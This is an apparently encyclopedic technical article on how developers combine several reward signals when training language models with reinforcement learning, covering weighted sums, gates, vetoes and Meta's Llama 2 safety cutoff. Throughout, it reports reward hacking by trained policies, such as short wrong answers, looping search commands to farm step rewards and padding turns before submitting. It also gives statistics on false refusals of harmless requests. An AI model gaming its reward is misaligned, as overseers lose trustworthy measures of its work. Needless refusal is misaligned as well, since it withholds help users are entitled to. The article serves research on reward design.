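# Gated, piecewise and judge-filtered combination of reward signals in language model training

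## How several rewards become one training signal

Developers usually finish training a large language model with reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, a scoring system gives each response a number called the reward, and a parameter update makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. Most developers want several things from a response. A solution to a maths problem should be right, fairly short, and laid out so that a program can find the answer. Medical advice should be safe as well as helpful. Each of these aims can have its own reward, but the training algorithm typically uses one number per response, so developers have to choose a formula that combines the rewards.

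The usual way to combine several rewards is a weighted sum, which is simple but lets a response make up for a low score on one reward with a high score on another. Several other formulas limit or prevent this, for instance by rewarding brevity only when the answer is correct, or by giving zero reward to a response that fails a safety check.

### Where the scores come from

The model in training is the *policy*. For any prompt it defines a probability distribution over possible responses, and training shifts that distribution.

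A *reward model* is one source of scores. In the standard recipe, described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), people compare responses to the same prompt, and developers train a second model on those choices to predict a score for human preference on any new response. Where a task has a checkable result, the reward model can be replaced by a *verifier*, a program that compares the final answer with a known one or runs unit tests on submitted code. A *judge* is a language model that grades a response or decides whether it passes a criterion. Judges are much cheaper than human graders, though Lambert cites work showing that they grade inconsistently and favour their own writing.

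Judges often use a *rubric*, a list of written criteria that they check one by one. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. Five of its ten criteria are tagged "hard rule" (exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period) and the other five are tagged "principle" (clear organisation, no irrelevant detail). The tags rank the criteria, but the formula that combines the verdicts determines whether the final reward reflects that ranking.

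All of these scores are stand-ins for what the developer wants, and a policy can raise them in ways that don't serve that goal, which is called *reward hacking*. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) uses the term for several distinct mechanisms, including exploiting a learned reward model, exploiting visible tests, tampering with the environment in which code runs, and neglecting unmeasured qualities. In the typical run Lambert describes, the training reward keeps climbing while quality, measured some other way, peaks and then declines.

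### From a score to an update

Most of the experiments on combining rewards use policy-gradient training. Its core is a short formula:

$$\Delta\theta \propto A \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $\pi_\theta$ the policy and $\theta$ its parameters. The gradient term is the direction to move the parameters to make $y$ more likely. The *advantage* $A$ is a number that measures how much better the response did than some baseline. The update makes the response more likely if $A$ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

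Methods differ in how they estimate $A$. The one that matters most here is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each with the rest:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}$$

Suppose the policy writes four responses to a maths problem, and a verifier gives 1 to the first and 0 to the other three. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct response has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The update pushes the probability of the correct response up strongly and the probability of each wrong one down a little.

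Two properties of this formula cause problems later. If all four responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. The advantages also depend only on the relative spacing of the rewards, so multiplying every reward by ten, or by a tenth, does not change them.

### The weighted sum and compensation

With $K$ rewards, the weighted sum is

$$R = w_1 R_1 + w_2 R_2 + \dots + w_K R_K$$

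and Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, describe adding the rewards and then running GRPO on the total as the general practice. *Compensation* means making up for failure on one reward by scoring well on another, which any such sum permits.

In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on maths problems with a correctness reward. In other runs they added a brevity reward of 1 for any response under 200 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). One problem asks for the remainder when $46^{925}$ is divided by 21. The model trained on correctness alone works through the modular arithmetic in 205 tokens and correctly answers 4. The model trained on the sum of the two rewards answers 1 in 8 tokens. The first response earns 1 for correctness and 0 for brevity, while the second earns 0 for correctness and 1 for brevity. Both total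 1, so the sum does not favour the right answer.

The effect on training shows up in a group. Take four responses, one long and correct, two short and wrong, one long and wrong:

| Response | Correct | Brief | Advantage, correctness only | Advantage, equal sum | Advantage, weights 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | +1.73 | +0.58 | +1.72 |
| B | 0 | 1 | −0.58 | +0.58 | −0.48 |
| C | 0 | 1 | −0.58 | +0.58 | −0.48 |
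| D | 0 | 0 | −0.58 | −1.73 | −0.76 |

The equal sum reinforces each of the two short wrong answers as strongly as the correct one, so short guesses become more common in the next group, and the imbalance can grow.

Weighting correctness more heavily fixes the problem in this group, as the last column shows, but not on harder prompts where every response is wrong. If all four responses are wrong and two of them are short, the rewards under the 0.9/0.1 weights are 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same as equal weights would give. Li and colleagues make the general point that when no response in the group succeeds at the main task, this division cancels the weight on the secondary reward, however small it was.

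A short wrong answer can also score higher than a long correct one. *LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a reward of 1 for a correct answer and subtracts a multiplier $\lambda$ times the fraction by which the response exceeds a token budget. With a budget of 1,000 tokens and $\lambda = 0.6$, a correct answer of 3,000 tokens is over by 2,000 tokens, twice the budget, so it loses 1.2 and scores −0.2, while a wrong answer within the budget scores 0. To prevent this, the method caps $\lambda$ so that even the longest permitted correct answer scores at least 0.

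Rubrics have the same problem, with more criteria to trade against each other. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of medical advice, edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how a summed rubric reward changed. Naming a concrete item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the critical recommendation lowered it by 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. An answer that drops the critical recommendation and mentions one extra item would therefore score well above the original. These figures describe the incentive, and a policy trained on this reward might not learn to exploit it.

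A policy can raise the total reward while becoming less accurate. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models on maths with equal weights on accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40 of a diagnostic run, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. Short, well-formatted wrong answers came to dominate, and recovery became harder because few groups of responses contained a correct one to learn from. Yuan and colleagues stress that adding the rewards together was enough to cause this, even if none of the three was faulty.

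Training on a sum of rewards can still improve performance on the main task, but it does not protect that performance. In the same experiments, equal weights cut the average accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on three maths benchmarks from 55.9 to 37.5 per cent, but raised that of DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base, a much weaker starting model, from 8.5 to 15.9 per cent.

Applying GRPO to a sum of rewards also loses information about how much better one response is than another. Liu and colleagues point out in *GDPO* that, in a group of two responses with two pass/fail rewards, a response that passes both checks gets the same advantage over a complete failure as a response that passes only one. They instead normalise each reward within the group before adding, which distinguishes the two cases. Because the rewards are still added, a high score on one can still compensate for a low score on another.

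### Rules that do not add

The table below lists the main alternatives. $R_P$ is the main reward and $R_A$ a secondary one; $s_i$ and $v_j$ are verdicts, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail; $t$ is a cutoff; and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. These are the simplest forms, and published versions vary.

| Rule | Formula | In plain words | Does it single out a reward? |
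|---|---|---|---|
| Piecewise selection | $R = R_1$ if $R_1 < t$, otherwise $R_2$ | One reward model sets the score below a cutoff, another above it | Yes: $R_1$ decides which score counts |
| Gate | $R = R_P + R_A \cdot \mathbf{1}[R_P \ge t]$ | The secondary reward counts only once the main one reaches the cutoff | Yes: the main reward |
| Minimum | $R = \min(R_1, \dots, R_K)$ | The response gets its worst score | No |
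| Conjunction | $R = s_1 s_2 \cdots s_K$ | 1 if every criterion holds, otherwise 0 | No |
| Veto | $R = R_0 \cdot v_1 v_2 \cdots v_M$ | The ordinary reward $R_0$ stands unless a designated check fails; then it is 0 | Yes: the designated checks |
| Vote | $R = \mathbf{1}[s_1 + \dots + s_K \ge m]$ | The response passes if at least $m$ of $K$ verdicts are favourable | No, if every vote counts equally |
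| Filter | Keep $y$ only if $v_1 = \dots = v_M = 1$ | A response that fails any check drops out of the training data | Yes: the checks decide, and other scores only rank survivors |

Piecewise selection is best known from Meta's Llama 2 chat models, where a low safety score replaces the helpfulness score. For pass/fail rewards, the minimum, the conjunction and a unanimous vote requirement all give the same result.

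A gate and a veto are easy to confuse, because both make one score depend on another. A failed gate withholds the secondary reward and leaves whatever the main reward was worth. A failed veto wipes out everything. *CARE* (2026) uses a veto for criteria written specifically to catch reward hacking: it multiplies the ordinary rubric score by the product of those checks, so one violation brings the total to zero. (The multiplication punishes only if the ordinary score is positive. A reward model that gives negative numbers would need a different floor.)

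Designers can also make a gate less strict. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero if a response fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two, but not if it only partly meets one. Mixtures of gates and weighted sums are also common. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes a conjunction within each of a few groups of criteria and a weighted sum across the groups, so groups can compensate for one another but criteria within a group cannot.

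In a GRPO group with some successes, a response that earns a reward of zero has a negative advantage, so the update makes it less likely. A filter instead discards the failed response, which then has no effect on the update. *The Perfect Blend* (Xu, Helenowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a system from Meta that implements both options. Rule-based and language-model judges examine every response, and failing any one of them marks it as a violation. One version of the training step makes violating responses less likely. The other learns only from responses that passed every judge and also scored well with the reward model.

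The last column of the table matters for how these rules behave in training. Li and colleagues call a rule *symmetric* if swapping the rewards never changes the result. Equal-weight sums, the minimum, the conjunction and one-judge-one-vote counts are symmetric. Sums with unequal weights, gates, vetoes and piecewise selection are not. A filter treats its checks alike but gives them all priority over the reward model. Li and colleagues prove, for a simplified learner, that a symmetric rule that gives credit for success on either reward alone ends up favouring the easier reward. The proof doesn't cover the minimum and the conjunction, because they give no credit for brevity without correctness.

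In the earlier example with four responses, a gate with correctness as the main reward gives a nonzero reward only to response A. The advantages are the same as for correctness alone, +1.73 for A and −0.58 for the rest. A fifth response that was both correct and brief would score higher than A, so training would still favor shorter correct answers. Under the minimum or the conjunction, all four responses score zero because none is both correct and brief. Every advantage is then zero, so training reinforces neither the short guesses nor the correct answer.

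These rules differ from penalties whose weights change during training. The LACONIC method of Liu and colleagues raises its length multiplier when the average response in a batch exceeds the budget and lowers it otherwise. *HIPO* (2026) similarly adjusts a multiplier to keep average compliance with system instructions above a target. At each step, these methods still compute a weighted sum, so a response can offset a failure on one reward with a high score on another, even when the batch meets its target on average. A gate or a veto instead applies the same fixed condition to each response separately.

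## Switching between reward models at a cutoff: the Llama 2 rule

The best-documented piecewise reward is the one Meta used to train its Llama 2 chat models. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, and a rule that picks one of the two scores for each response, based on a label on the prompt and a cutoff on the safety score. Because the rule never adds the scores, a helpful answer cannot compensate for a low safety score when the rule picks the safety score.

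### Why Meta trained two reward models

Meta's annotators compared pairs of responses under separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety, since detailed instructions for making a bomb can be helpful but unsafe. Earlier research had found that the two goals sometimes conflict. Touvron and colleagues argue that using two reward models makes the task easier, because a single model would have to learn both which response is better and how to tell adversarial prompts (those meant to provoke an unsafe response) from ordinary ones.

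Each model did best on its own test set. On pairs where annotators rated one response "significantly better", the safety model matched their choice 94.3 per cent of the time on the safety test set, against 89.9 per cent for the helpfulness model. On the helpfulness test set, the helpfulness model scored 80.7 per cent and the safety model 64.6. The gaps are smaller over all pairs, many of which were near-ties. The safety model led by 64.5 per cent to 62.8 on safety, and the helpfulness model by 63.2 to 56.2 on helpfulness. The paper doesn't compare the two with a single model trained on all the data, so the case for separate models depends partly on argument.

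The two models could disagree sharply about the same response. An explanation of how organisers set up a Ponzi scheme scored 0.21 for safety and 0.98 for helpfulness. A refusal to help a dealer sell cars that don't run scored 0.95 for safety and 0.20 for helpfulness.

### The combined reward, step by step

Call the safety score $R_s$ and the helpfulness score $R_h$, both between 0 and 1. For a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, the rule is

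$$R_c(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} R_s(y \mid x) & \text{if } x \text{ carries a safety tag, or } R_s(y \mid x) < 0.15 \\ R_h(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The tag marks prompts that might elicit an unsafe response. Three adjustments then turn $R_c$ into the final reward:

$$R = \operatorname{whiten}\!\left(\ln \frac{R_c}{1 - R_c}\right) - \beta \, D_{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The logarithm is the *logit* function, which reverses the step that squeezed the scores between 0 and 1, so 0.5 becomes 0, 0.15 becomes −1.7 and 0.80 becomes +1.4. It also stretches the ends of the scale. Going from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 0.70 to the logit, while going from 0.50 to 0.51 adds 0.04.

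*Whitening* conventionally means subtracting the mean of a batch of scores and dividing by their standard deviation. This keeps the ranking of the scores and fixes their spread. Touvron and colleagues found whitening important for stability and for balancing the reward against the last term. It also puts scores from both reward models on a common scale, where a logit of +1 for safety counts as much as a logit of +1 for helpfulness. Touvron and colleagues checked that each model's scores rose with human ratings of quality, but this doesn't show that the two scales match.

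The last term penalizes the policy $\pi_\theta$ for moving away from $\pi_0$, the policy from before this stage. $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much their distributions over responses differ. Meta set $\beta$ to 0.01 for its two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones. At 0.01, a divergence of 10 lowers the reward by 0.1, or a tenth of a standard deviation of the whitened scores. The penalty is partly meant to limit reward hacking, since a policy that stays near its starting point has less room to find responses that the reward models overrate.

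Meta optimized this reward with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that predates GRPO and estimates its baseline with a second network instead of a group of responses. Meta added PPO only for the last of the chat model's five versions. The earlier ones relied on rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

### What the cutoff catches

On Meta's safety test set, the 0.15 cutoff had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55. This means 89 per cent of the responses that scored below it were unsafe, and 55 per cent of all unsafe responses scored below it. The other 45 per cent of unsafe responses were false accepts, which receive their helpfulness score if the prompt is untagged.

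In Meta's safety data, 18 per cent of pairs contained one unsafe response and 35 per cent contained two, so about 44 per cent of responses were unsafe. If the test set had the same mix, 1,000 responses would include about 440 unsafe ones. The cutoff would flag about 242 of those, miss the other 198, and wrongly flag about 30 of the 560 safe ones. Meta chose a cutoff that rarely flags safe responses but misses many unsafe ones. According to a separate test of the safety model, a cutoff of 0.5 would have flagged 90.4 per cent of unsafe responses, though it would presumably have flagged more safe ones too.

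These figures come from adversarial prompts, the kind that Meta tagged. The safety score applies to tagged prompts whatever its value, so the cutoff matters only on untagged prompts, for which Touvron and colleagues give no precision or recall. Precision would probably be lower there, because unsafe responses to ordinary prompts are rare. If 1 per cent of responses were unsafe and the cutoff had the same error rates as on adversarial prompts, only about one in ten of the responses it flagged would be unsafe.

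Training can also make the misses more common. The Ponzi explanation's safety score of 0.21 is above the cutoff, so on an untagged prompt its reward would be its helpfulness score of 0.98, a logit of +3.9, and PPO would push the policy towards more answers like it. On a tagged prompt, its reward would be its safety score, a logit of −1.3.

### Crossing the cutoff

The table gives the logits before whitening when the safety score of a response to an untagged prompt rises from 0.14 to 0.16 and its helpfulness score stays fixed.

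| Helpfulness | Reward at safety 0.14 | Reward at safety 0.16 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | −1.8 | +3.9 | +5.7 |
| 0.80 | −1.8 | +1.4 | +3.2 |
| 0.15 | −1.8 | −1.7 | +0.1 |
| 0.05 | −1.8 | −2.9 | −1.1 |

When a small gain in safety moves a response past the cutoff, the rule switches from its safety score to its helpfulness score. The reward rises sharply if the response is helpful, but falls if its helpfulness score is below about 0.15, even though the response has become slightly safer.

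This can also happen far from the cutoff. On an untagged prompt, a polite refusal with a safety score of 0.93 and a helpfulness score of 0.07 gets a reward of −2.6, while a response with a safety score of 0.10, which the rule treats as unsafe, gets −2.2. So the rule does not put safety strictly first, even when the safety model is right about both responses. The reversal may do little harm where the policy can write a helpful and safe answer, because that answer gets a higher reward than either. It matters more on untagged prompts where a curt refusal is the best response available.

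Below the cutoff the reward is the safety score itself, whereas a veto would give zero. A response at 0.02 earns −3.9 and one at 0.10 earns −2.2, so the policy can still learn to make a bad response less bad. Above the cutoff, on untagged prompts, extra safety earns nothing: 0.16 and 0.99 are worth the same. (How policies behave around a jump like this is the subject of "What a model learns near a hard threshold".)

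### What the prompt tag does

On tagged prompts, helpfulness never counts toward the reward. This prevents a response with a safety score of 0.21, which passes the cutoff, from earning a higher reward by being helpful, but it also removes any direct incentive for the model to be helpful on those prompts.

Touvron and colleagues show several responses to one request for "hilariously spicy" jokes for a comedy roast, with the scores from both reward models. They do not say whether the prompt carried the tag, so the last two columns below give the logit with and without it.

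| Response | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward if untagged | Reward if tagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude insults | 0.05 | 0.65 | −2.9 | −2.9 |
| Insults, with a reminder to keep it in good fun | 0.18 | 0.66 | +0.7 | −1.5 |
| Declines offensive jokes, then offers mild ones | 0.91 | 0.48 | −0.1 | +2.3 |
| Declines, with general advice on humour | 0.94 | 0.41 | −0.4 | +2.8 |
| Declines, with similar advice | 0.93 | 0.38 | −0.5 | +2.6 |

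Without the tag, the second set of insults wins. With it, a refusal wins. The third response, which gives the user some usable jokes and scores 0.91 for safety, comes first under neither branch. (Insults are what the user asked for, so plenty of people would be happy with the untagged result.)

The safety model gave only a weak signal for telling a useful safe answer from a useless one. When both responses in a pair were safe, its ranking matched the annotators' only 56.9 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. It could in principle have favoured informative refusals over evasive ones, because Meta's guidelines asked for responses that explain the risks and add information where possible, and a tenth of the model's training data concerned helpfulness.

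A harmless prompt that was tagged would fare worse. Asked what "sex in a pan" (a dessert) tastes like, one version of the model tried to describe a dish and scored 0.53 for safety and 0.18 for helpfulness. Another warned against sexual activities with a pan and scored 0.92 for safety and 0.07 for helpfulness. Tagging the prompt would therefore make training favour the second reply instead of the first.

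### What Meta measured

Touvron and colleagues measured how often models refused legitimate requests because of irrelevant safety concerns, which they called false refusals. They trained models on about 0.9 million helpfulness examples, varied the safety data from none to all of about 0.1 million examples, and used a classifier to detect refusals in the responses. As the safety data increased, the false refusal rate rose from 0.006 per cent (one response) to 0.05 per cent (eight responses) on ordinary helpfulness prompts, and from 15 to 27 per cent on 210 borderline prompts that looked dangerous but weren't. For example, a model responded to a request for a recipe for "Christmas crack", a sweet, with a lecture on cocaine.

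The average safety score improved greatly over the same range while the average helpfulness score stayed level. The false refusals were concentrated in a small class of prompts, so an average can easily hide them. Meta also warned users that its safety tuning sometimes went too far.

The experiment varied the amount of safety data, so it does not test the piecewise rule. Another comparison found that a checkpoint trained with adversarial prompts in the reinforcement learning stage had higher safety scores than one trained without them, with no visible loss of helpfulness. This does not test the rule either, because only the prompts changed. Touvron and colleagues report no run that replaces the rule with a weighted sum, drops the tag or moves the cutoff. The finished models had low rates of safety violations in human evaluation, but how much the rule contributed to this is unknown.

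### Routing outlived the cutoff

Later developers still choose a scorer according to the prompt, and many now do so by task. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes rule-based checks for questions with verifiable answers and a reward model for the rest. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) covers more than 20 tasks, each with its own scoring criteria. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) routes logic and code to rule-based checkers, science and maths to model-based verifiers, and open-ended requests to a reward model. In a 450-step training comparison, the model-based verifiers beat a standard rule-based maths checker by 2.0 per cent on average.

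*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) chooses the reward model by prompt, much as Llama 2's tag does. Each general prompt comes from either a safety dataset or a helpfulness dataset, and the matching reward model scores the response. The safety model scores the whole response, including the reasoning, while the helpfulness model scores only the final part meant for the user. There is no cutoff, so the safety model never scores an unsafe answer to a prompt in the helpfulness dataset. Llama 2's rule would have caught some of those answers. The policy can also still learn to exploit whichever reward model is selected. DeepSeek found that longer use of the preference-based rewards could lead to reward hacking, so it confined them to the last 400 of 1,700 training steps.

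*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) also uses separate safety and helpfulness reward models, both built on Llama 3. Meta's later system, *The Perfect Blend*, instead uses judges as hard constraints. None of these recipes switches from one reward model to the other when a safety score crosses a cutoff such as 0.15.

Much of the change since 2023 concerns refusals. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) distinguishes between harmful and safe prompts in the reward model's training data. For harmful prompts, the preferred response is safe and the rejected one is unsafe. For safe prompts, the preferred response helps and the rejected one refuses. *AlphaAlign* (2025) builds a similar distinction into the reward itself, rewarding refusals of malicious requests and penalising refusals of benign ones. *SafeSearch* (2025), which trains models that search the web, still assigns rewards by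 dataset, but on its safety prompts an unsafe answer gets a negative score and a safe one scores higher if it is more helpful.

OpenAI made a related change for GPT-5. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) multiply a helpfulness score by a safety score on every safety-related prompt, with both scores between 0 and 1. A severe violation gets a safety score of zero, so it receives no reward. A bare refusal scores low because it is unhelpful, but a refusal that offers safe alternatives can score well. With Meta's scores for the comedy roast, the product is highest for the mild jokes, at 0.44, compared with 0.39 for the better of the two refusals and 0.12 for the insults with the reminder. A borderline response can still make up for a middling safety score by being more helpful.

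In a controlled comparison, OpenAI trained one model to refuse unsafe requests and another with the new method. Human reviewers rated 90 per cent of the second model's responses safe, against 87 per cent for the first. They found the second more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and the first in 30 per cent. OpenAI's automated grading rated the second slightly less safe on malicious requests. The models also differed in their supervised training, so the gain isn't all due to multiplying the rewards. Still, the result suggests that counting helpfulness on risky prompts, which Llama 2's rule never did, need not reduce safety much.

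The nearest relative of the Llama 2 rule is in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), about a safety classifier from Alibaba's Qwen team. The team first considered a reward of 1 for any response the classifier judged safe and 0 for anything else, and noted that a policy could learn to satisfy it by refusing everything. Their alternative starts from a helpfulness score $h$:

$$R = \begin{cases} \min(-10, h) & \text{if the reasoning or the answer is unsafe} \\ \min(-5, h) & \text{if the response is a refusal} \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

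A classifier's safe-or-unsafe label replaces the numerical cutoff, and there is no prompt tag. Taking the minimum also removes the oddity in Meta's rule. If $h$ stays the same, a response that goes from unsafe to safe can never lose reward, because the rule removes a cap instead of switching to a different score. The drawback is a flatter signal among unsafe responses, because all those with $h$ above −10 get exactly −10, however bad they are. The team dropped prompts for which eight sampled responses were all safe or all unsafe, to keep those that gave the policy something to learn from.

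The training prompts were all harmful requests, so the penalty of 5 pushes the policy towards safe answers that do more than refuse. Whether it learns to give them depends on the classifier. On one benchmark, about one in six responses that the classifier labelled as refusals were not refusals, and in training a legitimate answer mislabelled this way would lose its reward. An unsafe answer that the classifier passes receives its full helpfulness score, just as it would above Meta's cutoff.

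## Paying a secondary reward only when the main one is met

Unlike Llama 2's rule, which swaps one score for another, a gate only decides whether the secondary reward counts. Most gates fit one formula:

$$R = R_P + g \cdot R_A$$

$R_P$ and $R_A$ are the main and secondary rewards, as before, and $g$ is the gate, which is 0 when shut. Designs differ in which signal sets $g$, in what $R_A$ contains, and in what a response still earns while the gate is shut. (A very common use, paying for brevity only when the answer is right, has its own section, "Length and efficiency rewards paid only for correct answers".)

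### Four forms of gate

| Form | Gate $g$ | How it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Hard condition | $\mathbf{1}[R_P \ge t]$ | All at once, when the main reward reaches $t$ |
| Product | $R_P$ | In proportion to the main reward |
| Smooth gate | $R_P \, \sigma(R_P)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ | By degrees, as the main reward rises |
| Milestone gate | $\mathbf{1}[\text{milestone reached}]$ | All at once, when an agent gets to a set point in its task; $R_A$ is the total of rewards from each step |

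For example, a model might answer questions using a search tool. Its main reward is the overlap between its answer and the reference answer, scored from 0 to 1. It also gets a secondary reward of 0.1 for each well-formed search, but only if it gives an answer, even a wrong one.

| Attempt | $R_P$ | $R_A$ | Plain sum | Hard, $t = 1$ | Hard, $t = 0.5$ | Product | Smooth | Milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
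| A: right, 2 searches | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.15 | 1.20 |
| B: half right, 6 searches | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.10 | 0.50 | 1.10 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.10 |
| C: wrong, 12 searches | 0 | 1.2 | 1.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.20 |
| D: no answer, 15 searches | 0 | 1.5 | 1.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the plain sum, GRPO gives the right answer an advantage of −0.33 and the attempt that never answers an advantage of +1.67. All the gates stop D from benefiting, but the milestone gate still gives C as much reward as A, because a wrong answer is enough to open it.

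A high secondary reward can also make up for a lower main reward among responses that pass the gate. With the cutoff at 0.5, two more searches would raise B to 1.30, above the right answer. The product and the smooth gate make this harder but don't rule it out if the secondary reward can grow without limit. A bare product, $R_P \cdot R_A$ with no separate main term, is worse because it gives B 0.30 and A only 0.20. In this example, only the hard gate at full marks keeps every partly right answer below every right one, but it doesn't reward B for searching well.

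### A correctness gate for a search agent

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes how a search agent with 4 billion parameters behaved when trained on a weighted sum of five reward terms. The sum rewarded word overlap with the reference answer (F1) and how well the retrieved passages supported the answer (grounding). It penalized the number of searches, near-duplicate queries and malformed tool calls.

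Around step 500, held-out exact-match accuracy averaged about 26.8 per cent. By step 1,000 the training reward had risen to about 0.50, while accuracy had fallen to about 19.9 per cent. Grounding was about 88 per cent, and the agent made roughly one search per question. The policy had improved on grounding, cost and redundancy while becoming less accurate, which a policy can do by searching once and copying an answer from the results. At step 1,302 the run collapsed into overlong, truncated responses. Verma doubled the length limit, and the run collapsed again at step 1,416, so the limit was probably not the cause.

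The replacement was a smooth gate:

$$R = F_1 + F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\,(w_g G - w_c C - w_r D - w_a M)$$

$G$ is grounding, $C$ cost, $D$ duplicate queries and $M$ malformed calls, each with its own weight. The gate is 0 when F1 is 0, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5 and 0.73 when F1 is 1. Since $\sigma(F_1)$ only moves from 0.50 to 0.73, most of the gate's variation comes from the multiplication by F1, and the result is close to a plain product.

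Verma prefers this to a hard gate partly because it keeps the reward differentiable. That reason is weak, because policy-gradient training differentiates only the log-probability of the response, not the reward. Verma's other reason is better. An almost-right answer with good grounding scores a little above an almost-right guess, so the policy can start learning to ground its answers before it gets them fully right.

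Three of the four gated terms are penalties, which don't apply when the gate is shut, so a wrong answer after fifteen near-identical searches gets no extra penalty. If the penalties are large, the gate can also make a right answer score lower than a wrong one. At F1 = 1, the total falls below zero once the bracket drops below −1.37, while a completely wrong answer always gets zero. A designer who gates penalties therefore has to cap them.

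Verma reports that the gate stopped the hacking. In ablations (runs with one part of the design removed), the agent without a gate kept training but got worse, and the agent trained on F1 alone collapsed and called the search tool excessively. The second result suggests that the behavioural rewards were worth keeping.

The evidence comes from one author's runs, and the measurements are noisy. Two 500-question evaluations of the same best checkpoint gave 30.8 and 23.1 per cent, a larger gap than the fall that Verma attributes to hacking. Verma also puts the run-to-run standard deviation at about 5 points, so establishing a 5-point difference would take about 16 runs per design. The later collapses make the diagnosis more believable than the accuracy figures alone would. The section "Gates and weighted sums compared in the same training runs" covers more direct comparisons, including one for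 the Trust-Anchored Gating method.

### Gating step rewards in long tasks

Step rewards pile up over a long task, which makes compensation easier. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to fix bugs in real code repositories within 15 turns. The outcome reward has four levels:

- −2 if the agent never submits its work
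- −1 if it submits without having changed anything
- 0 if its patch fails the tests
- 10 if its patch passes

Each turn can also earn up to 0.4: 0.1 for correct format, 0.1 for a tool call that runs, and up to 0.2 for the choice of tool.

If these rewards are added together, an agent that runs harmless commands for 15 turns and never submits gets −2 + 6 = 4, while one that submits a failing patch after five turns gets 2. The agent trained on the sum learned to repeat the text-search command `grep` until its turns ran out. Its total reward kept rising while its outcome reward fell.

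Sun, Li and colleagues propose Gated Reward Accumulation, which gives the agent the step rewards only if it submits a patch that changes something. Under this rule, the looping agent gets −2. (The printed formula would also withhold the step rewards for a failing patch, but the description and the ablation both include them.) A smaller gate applies within each turn, where a call with broken format gets no reward for the choice of tool.

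The results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, are averages over three random seeds:

| Model | Submitted | Submitted with changes | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.6% | 19.6% | 0.2% |
| Plain sum, 100 steps | 1.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Gate, 75 steps | 93.8% | 22.4% | 0.2% |
| Gate, 100 steps | 80.6% | 17.2% | 0.2% |

The gate prevented the collapse but did not teach the model to fix bugs. Most of the extra submissions were empty. At step 75, about 71 per cent of all attempts ended in a submission with no changes, up from 28 per cent before training. Those attempts earned no step rewards, so the increase was presumably due to the outcome reward, which is −1 for an empty submission and −2 for no submission. On 50 Linux kernel crashes the gain was broader, with submissions that contained changes rising from 12 to 42 per cent by step 75, though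 the model solved none of the crashes.

Training results depended on when step rewards counted. When they always counted, submissions and changes both fell to zero after 75 steps. When they counted only for a working patch, training stayed stable but improved more slowly than when they counted for any submission. Step rewards helped somewhat, as long as the agent couldn't collect them without finishing.

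The agent can still exploit the chosen threshold. A failing patch can earn 6 after 15 turns, but the same patch can earn only 2 after five, so the agent does best to use up its turns and then submit any edit.

For web agents that fill in forms, Verma suggests splitting rewards by when they apply. Format, safety and loop penalties always apply. Progress rewards require checking the page, for instance that the fields hold the right values, because rewarding each click teaches the agent to keep clicking. Efficiency rewards apply only after success or verified progress. The terms that always apply need care, since Verma also describes the familiar failure in which a format reward reaches its maximum while accuracy stays at zero.

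### The reverse gate

Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, reverse this arrangement, using the secondary signal only when the main one has failed. The secondary signal comes from a *process reward model*, which is trained to score each step of a solution. If a group of sampled solutions contains both right and wrong answers, the verifier alone sets the advantages, as in ordinary GRPO. If every answer is wrong, the step scores set the advantages instead. If every answer is right, the policy gets no update from that prompt.

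When the step scores are in use, each step gets credit for itself and everything after it:

$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k}, \qquad A_{i,j} = \frac{c_{i,j} - \bar{c}}{\sigma(c)}$$

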